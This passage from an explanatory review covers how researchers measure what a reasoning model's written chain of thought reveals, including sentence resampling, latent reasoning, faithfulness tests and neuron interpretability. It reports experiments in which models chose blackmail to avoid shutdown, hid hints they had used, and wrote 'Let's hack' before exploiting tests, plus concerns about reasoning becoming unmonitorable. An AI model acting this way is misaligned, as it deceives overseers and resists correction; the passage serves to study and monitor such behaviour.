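The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including those in which it backtracked, influenced the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or calculated.

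One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

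Two further methods use the model's attention. The first identifies attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and those sentences also tended to be about plans, uncertainty or checking. The second blocks all attention to one sentence at a time and measures how the predictions in each later sentence change. In the binary example, this linked the decision to recheck the figure of 20 with the later sentence that stated the discrepancy. The effects of blocking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking measures direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that would never normally occur.

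### Ideas that come back

In the example with 80% and 50%, the idea in S may still appear later in some of the continuations. Suppose it appears in 20 of the 40, which give "19" 80% of the time, while the other 20 give that answer 20% of the time. The average is 50%, but removing the idea altogether lowers the rate from 80% to 20%, and D rises from 0.22 to 0.83.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling again from the point where the idea reappears, each time it does. They count the attempts it takes to remove the idea and call this number the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never appears.

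Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly affected the decision (D was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, whereas the simpler measure had shown little difference between types of sentence. Macar and colleagues don't regard this as definitive evidence about self-preservation, since a model might represent such a goal without writing it down, and they tested only one scenario.

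They also found that handwritten changes can be misleading. Inserting their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern usually had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail entirely. The contrast was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion, where 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own changed the plan. An edit may therefore have no effect because the sentence didn't fit, rather than because its subject doesn't matter.

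Influence on a model's answer can also be spread over a whole reasoning trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, added the part they kept to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence.

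Analysing one trace this way takes a lot of computation, roughly 30 million tokens for 144 sentences with 100 continuations each, averaging about 2,100 tokens per continuation. To study how Qwen3-8B judged job applications, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 traces for each version of an application, but only one new continuation per sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. The groups of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and a white man, averaged over eight CVs, though the statistical link was significant for only five. Both kinds of resampling identify influential text, but they don't explain how the network came to write that text or how it uses it.

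### How the text fixes the model's state

A model passes information forward through its activations as well as the words it writes, because at each step it can attend to the activations at all earlier positions. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rhyme about a carrot, for example, its activations at the end of the first line already indicated a rabbit. Later passes could use this information before the word "rabbit" appeared in the text.

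But the prompt, the text so far and the weights together determine those activations. The software stores them only to save time. Deleting them and running the model on the same text again would reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences. The random draws that produced the text affect later passes only through the tokens they selected. Resampling works because each continuation starts from the same state as the original trace did at that point. The transplanted reasoning could behave differently from the original because removing the hint from the prompt changed the activations at every later token.

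The generated text determines the model's internal state but doesn't reveal it. For example, a reader can see the word "Wait" but not the vector at that position, which may represent an error the model has detected or several possible next steps. Understanding that vector still requires the methods used to interpret a single forward pass.

However, the model can perform only a limited number of serial steps without writing a token. An attention head in layer 20 can read only what the first 19 layers produced at earlier positions. Each hidden step therefore moves the calculation to a later layer until none are left, and only a written token can return the result to the first layer. A calculation that needs more steps must pass through the text, although people may not understand the form it takes there.

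### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models remove this limit. Instead of sampling a token and feeding its embedding into the next pass, they feed back the vector itself. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the input at one position is the final-layer activation from the position before:

eₜ₊₁ = hₜ

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, whereas a vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Feeding vectors back into the model involves no sampling, so gradients can pass through the whole chain, and the prompt and weights still determine every vector. But because intermediate results return to the first layer without being written as text, a hidden calculation can have many more sequential steps than the network has layers, and researchers have no sentences to read or replace.

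Early results on models that reason in vectors instead of text are somewhat reassuring. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two designs, Coconut and CODI, in models with at most about a billion parameters, each using six vectors as its reasoning. On two sets of logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all six vectors. On arithmetic problems, the models needed at least some of them. One problem required 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and reading the vectors with the logit lens gave 30, 40 and 70 in that order. When the models answered correctly, the researchers could recover a complete known solution in up to 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

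Vectors can also be necessary without containing any reasoning. *CALR* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the researchers removed or randomised its vectors, but only to 0.42 when they substituted vectors from a different problem. The vectors evidently acted as a signal to answer, and the solution came from elsewhere.

Reasoning entirely in vectors remains a research technique. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, says that existing frontier models write their reasoning in English. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out one reason, which is that people can write example reasoning for a model to imitate in training but cannot write example vectors. Training a model to reason in vectors is also slower, according to *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), because the software often has to compute the vectors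 one after another.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a smaller step in this direction. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises a report that the model sends activations through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates the idea with a four-layer network. If the activations go through the second and third layers three times, they pass through eight layers in all, much as in a deeper network. The model still writes tokens, but it can do more computation between them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report, and said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

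It is unclear how much the looping matters. Gizmodo quotes an OpenAI researcher who says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor because the model is more intelligent, not because its architecture changed. But Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study that lists architecture as one cause of the decline in written reasoning from GPT-5 to Astra.

### Diffusion models and game-playing search

Image diffusion models also run a network many times to produce one result. They start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, often over dozens of steps. Explaining one step doesn't explain the finished picture either. But in the standard design, each step receives only the current noisy image, the step number and the user's prompt, not the activations from earlier steps. Because the images are continuous, researchers can also in principle compute gradients from the finished picture back to the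 initial noise if the sampling procedure adds no new noise along the way, though this takes a lot of memory. The need to explain many passes together therefore isn't specific to language models, but the break in the gradient comes from sampling discrete tokens.

A program such as AlphaZero evaluates many possible future positions before each move. Its choices are discrete, so gradients don't pass through the search. But people wrote the search procedure, and the program can record which positions it examined, how often it returned to each and how it rated them. Researchers still have to interpret the network that rates the positions, but they already know the rule that combines the ratings. A language model has no separate search procedure of this kind. Its learned weights determine when it makes a plan, checks a result or abandons an approach, so researchers have to discover how it organises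 its reasoning as well as what it does at each step. Its intermediate results are at least easier to read than a diffusion model's, because they are usually in words, whereas a half-finished image may show little more than blurred shapes.

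## Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

A chain of thought is written in words, so people can read it without a probe or a dictionary of features. But a model can write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in some other way, so the text explains the answer only if it is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an older definition, under which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

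### A readable record or a misleading one

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and government, calls written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety because people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. An image classifier, by contrast, outputs only scores for its labels, so anyone who wants its intermediate results has to interpret its activations.

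The argument by Korbak and colleagues depends on how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards only the final answer, reasoning that looks good earns no extra reward, so the reasoning can reveal intentions that the answer would not. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues say a model might write such things down because the task takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, or just out of habit. They consider habit much less dependable.

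Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that trusting the written reasoning can be dangerous. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe this will look for the wrong fault. They might have done better with no explanation, because they would have had to examine the vision system. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

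The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues want to keep it for communication and check it against the model's internals. They differ mainly in what they want from the text. Korbak and colleagues want to use it to detect some misbehaviour, which requires less than explaining a medical diagnosis, the kind of use that concerns Barez and colleagues.

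Barez and colleagues call reasoning faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that influenced the answer. Most experiments test only one of these requirements, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One kind of test adds something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct option for every example question in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations argued for the wrong answers in detail without ever mentioning the pattern. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that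 if the prompts differ only in the pattern, and the pattern changes the answers but none of the explanations mention it, then the answers can't depend only on the stated reasons.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and code that appeared to grade the answer. The disclosure rate is

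(answers changed by the hint, with the hint mentioned) / (all answers changed by the hint)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

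Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The kind of model and its training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models disclosed 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion, but only 35.5% of what Young calls consistency hints. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

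These rates depend on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance on hints based on opinion. A keyword search also counts reasoning as acknowledging a hint when it mentions the hint only to compare it with a finished answer.

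It is also hard to establish that the model used the hint at all. In an early version of the test, Anthropic took questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered incorrectly, added a hint to the right answer, and assumed that any correct answer came from the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this assumption by asking the model 198 questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. The early test counted such correct guesses as uses of the hint, so it exaggerated how often the reasoning conceals one. Anthropic later corrected for guesses spread evenly across the options, but METR points out that a model may rule out some options before guessing.

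### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore used pairs of plain questions that reverse a comparison. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200. In the example they show, its reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was "yes", but the model said "no" 126 times out of 200. In one such answer, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible when read alone, but the two contradict each other.

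The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning. Claude's rate was slightly higher with the longest allowance, partly because it produced made-up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

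Changing the wording might also change which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictions without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains all the contradictions, because their probes could partly predict the lean towards "yes" or "no" from the activations before the reasoning began. They don't claim to have established the cause, and they note that consistent answers would not prove that the reasoning describes the internal computation, since their test measures only behaviour.

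The low contradiction rates for reasoning models are compatible with the low disclosure rates in the hint experiments, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs of questions, while Chen and colleagues counted omissions only among answers that a hint had changed.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, cutting the reasoning short shouldn't change the answer. *LIFT* (2025) expresses this test as a formula. For a question x, an answer y and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the importance of everything from step i onwards is

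sᵢ = ln p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ) − ln p(y | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.90 with the full reasoning and 0.30 with only the first two steps. Then s₃ is ln(0.90/0.30) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the probability is already 0.88 after two steps, s₃ is only about 0.02, and the rest of the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model this way in 2023, counting changed answers instead of using probabilities. The last column gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut the reasoning:

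| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On easy science questions, the model could apparently answer without the reasoning it wrote. On logic questions, its answers depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning barely improved accuracy. Inserting a mistake into one step and letting the model continue from there gave almost the same ranking of tasks by how much the answers depended on the reasoning.

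Rows of dots didn't help, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of the written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed when another model reworded the reasoning, which counts against the idea that this model's choice of words carried hidden useful information.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this holds for other model families. According to Xin's summary of that paper in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models disappeared after correcting for their preference for certain answer letters, and the corrected measure closely followed accuracy.

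Xin's own experiment uses a task like the one with the cups, where every correct intermediate result is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 2 turns ABCD into BACD. Swapping the contents of boxes 2 and 3 then gives BCAD. If Xin replaces BACD with CABD in the model's text, a model that relies on the text should end with CBAD, while one that tracks the arrangement internally should still end with BCAD.

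The share of answers that followed the altered text rose from 16–18% in the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) to 97–100% in those with 14 billion. Small models often failed to follow the change because they made mistakes. But among the more capable models, reliance still increased with size when Xin counted only problems where the model's original steps were correct. Without written steps, no capable model did better than chance on four or more swaps.

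The two trends are compatible. A larger model can answer more school science questions without reasoning, so it relies on its written reasoning less often. None of Xin's models could do a long list of swaps internally, and the larger ones were better at using what they had written. Lanham and colleagues saw part of this pattern in addition problems, where models relied more on their reasoning when the sums were longer. However, Xin tested only one artificial task with a fixed format and switched off the long reasoning mode of the models that had one.

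A model's written reasoning may leave out some influences on its answer, even when cutting the reasoning changes that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. Later steps can depend on the written reasoning in general without depending on every number in it.

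### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since no readable text could list all the many influences that a forward pass combines. They gave hints to three small models and found that, by the usual criterion, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful. In one of their other tests on the same texts, replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and type of hint. In those cases, the text had contributed to the answer although it didn't mention the hint.

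They also sampled the reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that the model often omits the hint for lack of space. But this measure can be high even when a single sample is unlikely to mention the hint. If each sample has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. For hints in metadata or in the formatting of the options, extra samples made little difference.

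Their last experiment suggests that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing which arguments the model writes down. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that reasoning written with a hint present still carries the hint's influence when it is moved to a prompt without the hint. In such cases the written argument helps produce the answer, but a reader can't see why the model wrote that argument.

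A model may also leave out a hint, such as a note that the answer is A, because using it takes no reasoning and there is little to write down. METR tested this by making clues harder to use. Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. They wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer, and others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. For each clue, they measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing anything first.

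METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, counting reasoning as faithful if it either showed the major steps or mentioned the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful because a reader can see each step, even though the model gave a false source for the calculation. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written steps to use the clue, the researchers found only three that may have failed this test. Under the stricter criterion, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the reasoning was unreliable even for complex clues.

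When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs show one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and others that work out the result more precisely. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one. It writes this explanation after finding the sum, so the addition doesn't depend on it. But if a model has to write down a carried digit and read it back to complete a long calculation, that digit is part of the calculation.

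### Measuring how much the text reveals

Since written reasoning never reports everything, some researchers measure whether it reveals enough for a particular purpose, a property they call monitorability. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It was almost as accurate when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning, presumably because a text that doesn't properly solve a hard problem is suspicious even if it never mentions a clue.

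The value of such a detector depends on how common the behaviour is. If 100 out of 100,000 runs involve a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. The test also favoured the detector in some ways. The researchers had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise often ignored, and the runs with clues involved harder problems than those without.

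*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier method, in which a language model rates the written reasoning for legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person could follow it, and it has coverage if it contains what a person would need to reach the same answer. Developers can track these ratings from one model to the next. But a complete argument written to justify a hinted answer could score well on both, so the ratings can't replace experiments that change the prompt or the reasoning.

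Improving a model's score on one measure of whether its written reasoning explains its answer may not improve its score on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that alter the text with tests that change the model's weights to make it forget a reasoning step, and finds that the two kinds of test are related but not interchangeable.

The reasoning could also become less readable. Korbak and colleagues expected that more reinforcement learning might make it drift from ordinary language, and that grading the reasoning might teach models to write what graders like to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending its looped design until people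 can no longer read any of the reasoning. The advantage over image classifiers therefore depends on developers' choices about training and architecture, and future language models could lack it.

### Which questions written reasoning can answer

An admission in the text is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and in 1% of the cases where it didn't (an invented figure). If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model used the hint, a mention raises that probability to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 96%. Silence lowers it only to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.99), or 43%. Reasoning that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer, at least when the influence needs no written steps.

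For a long calculation or plan, the text is better evidence of how the model reached its answer, because later steps have to use what the model wrote earlier. Researchers can confirm this for a particular task by checking that the model fails without written steps and that changing a step changes the answer accordingly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that treats such text as a computational state stored outside the network, which describes it better than calling it a report to the reader. It also cites evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so only part of the text may affect the answer.

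Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons as predictions about its behaviour. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors a model cited as decisive and checks whether the model's answer changes as its reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is that the income is too low, raising the income should change the decision. This is similar to Sharkey and colleagues' test of whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour.

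Researchers should test whether an applicant's name influenced a model's hiring decision by changing the name and comparing the decisions, whatever the written reasoning mentions. METR gives the example of a model using protected characteristics to judge a CV, which is so simple that the reasoning may contain no trace of it.

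## Direct comparisons with models of images, proteins and genomes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wrote that researchers had seen polysemantic neurons in vision models, but that the problem "seems especially severe in standard transformer language models". They gave this as an impression, without a matching count for a vision model. Other researchers had told them of similar difficulties with language models, and they noted that people rarely publish such failures. They couldn't tell whether success varied because of the models, the methods or the definition of "interpretable".

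To measure the difference, researchers would have to compare a language model with a model that differs from it only in the kind of data it learned from. The architecture, the training task, the number of parameters and the amount of data should match. So should the method of finding features and the test of whether people understand them. In practice, a change of data usually brings other changes with it:

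| Model | Architecture | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style language model | Transformer | Predict the next token |
| BERT | Transformer | Predict hidden tokens |
| Supervised vision transformer | Transformer | Classify photographs |
| CLIP | Often a transformer | Match photographs with captions |
| ESM-2, a protein model | Transformer | Predict hidden amino acids |
| Evo2, a genome model | Attention and convolution | Predict the next DNA letter |

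Comparing language models with vision transformers shows what changes when the data differ but the architecture is roughly the same. Protein and genome models also keep a training task close to language modelling, but their data contain no human words.

### The share of neurons that people can explain

Elhage and colleagues did measure how many neurons people could explain, but in two kinds of language model. In one kind, they replaced the MLP's usual nonlinear function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

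SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The activations (4, 0, 0, 0) stay about the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses one neuron therefore shrinks less than one spread over four.

With this change alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step that rescales the layer's activations returned performance to normal.

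At each of five model sizes, evaluators judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model without knowing which model each neuron came from. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, usually looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it was 33% in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model. The difference at that size is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

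Both kinds of model learned from text and performed equally well, so the low share of readable neurons in ordinary models depends partly on their architecture, not only on learning language.

But the SoLU models may have hidden other features. The normalisation step can enlarge weak activations again, so a feature spread over many neurons may still be passed on. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. He did not sort the examples blind, so the result could be biased. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looks only at the activations before normalisation could wrongly believe they had understood all the features.

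They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test itself. The strongest examples show only what strongly activates a neuron, which may also respond more weakly to other things. The 35% and 60% figures are therefore shares of neurons that look clear at first glance.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a language model needs for a particular task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

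To test a circuit C, they left its neurons alone and fixed all the other neurons at their average activations. Its faithfulness is

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give a value near 0. By this standard, neurons are a sparse basis if a small circuit passes both tests.

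A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and SAE features needed circuits of about the same size. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger. Second, they chose the circuits with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating each neuron's share of the output.

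A sparse circuit can still be unintelligible, because neither test measures what the neurons mean. Suppose each of the 200 neurons responds to five unrelated things, only one of which occurs in these short sentences. The circuit would pass both tests, but a label based on the sentences would be wrong for most other texts. Both results can be right, because Elhage and colleagues' evaluators looked for a meaning that holds across many texts, whereas Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed for one task. The models also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that a newer type of MLP, which Llama uses, may have let models represent more features without losing sparsity.

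Some of the neurons do have useful descriptions. When Llama answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, written by another model, and sorted them into six groups much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found with a transcoder. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. Changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

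The other 234 neurons are harder to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their work is good evidence against dismissing neurons in language models. But they tested no vision model, so it doesn't show whether an equally hard visual task would need as many neurons.

### What people can predict about vision models

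The best human studies of this kind are on image models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

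With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and from about a million training images to 400 million, but the larger ones were no easier to interpret. None did better than GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. (Even the largest had fewer parameters than GPT-2 Small, so the study doesn't cover the scale of current language models.)

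The 80% score also depended on using the images that activated the unit most strongly, which made the task easier. When the researchers tested two of the models with new images that activated the unit somewhat less strongly, at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply. As with the SoLU neurons, an explanation based on the strongest examples gives little information about the rest.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* found a further problem with the test. It replaced the nine strongest examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weak examples to rule out the wrong image. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. Subtracting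 the new baselines reverses the order, leaving ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with 27.

The same researchers designed a test in which participants couldn't rely on eliminating a wrong answer. Participants studied an SAE feature's strongest examples and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four newer models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Two had learned from images alone and two from images with captions, so exposure to language doesn't explain the lower scores. Features active in a small area were easier to locate, which suggests one reason for the differences. But the study included only six models, so many other properties could vary along with this one.

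All of these differences arose between image models, so a fair comparison with language would have to specify which image model.

### Whether small models are easier

The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who wrote that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". He was objecting to a diagram in which models become harder to understand as they get stronger, then easier again.

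The person who drew the diagram, evidently Chris Olah, replied that it was a vague intuition based on informal observations. He said that a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. He also reported quite a few readable neurons in AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, and more in InceptionV1. These observations don't contradict Zimmermann and colleagues, whose comparison starts with InceptionV1, since image models may have become more readable up to that point and not since.

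He suspected that superposition is the main cause of difficulty in interpreting language models, because their features seem much sparser than those of vision models, meaning that each is active on a much smaller share of inputs. The argument is consistent with the small-network experiments on superposition, but he gave no measurements of how rare features are in either kind of model.

In the blinded test, about a third of neurons in ordinary language models looked interpretable at every size, from one layer to 64, so a single neuron doesn't clearly become harder to read as the model grows. A one-layer model is easier to understand as a whole partly because each MLP neuron affects the output scores directly, and researchers can read that effect from the weights. In a deeper model, the neuron also affects other neurons. Small image classifiers may lack the one-layer model's advantage for reasons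 other than depth. One commenter suggested that they need many parameters just to turn pixels into meaningful features, while discrete inputs lend themselves to clean algorithms. Another pointed out that a tiny transformer also does much less, so there is less to explain.

### Labelling features of proteins and genomes

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found interpretable features by training SAEs on the activations of vision transformers at individual image patches. Anyone can look at the patches and suggest a label. A protein model takes strings such as "MGPPGPP", in which each letter stands for an amino acid, and most people can't see what two such strings have in common.

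Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, therefore used labels biologists had already assigned. They studied a small version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and represents each position with 320 numbers, and trained SAEs with 10,240 entries on each layer. They compared where each entry was active with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that marks features such as binding sites along each protein.

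The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of active positions that have the label) and recall R (the share of labelled cases that the entry finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

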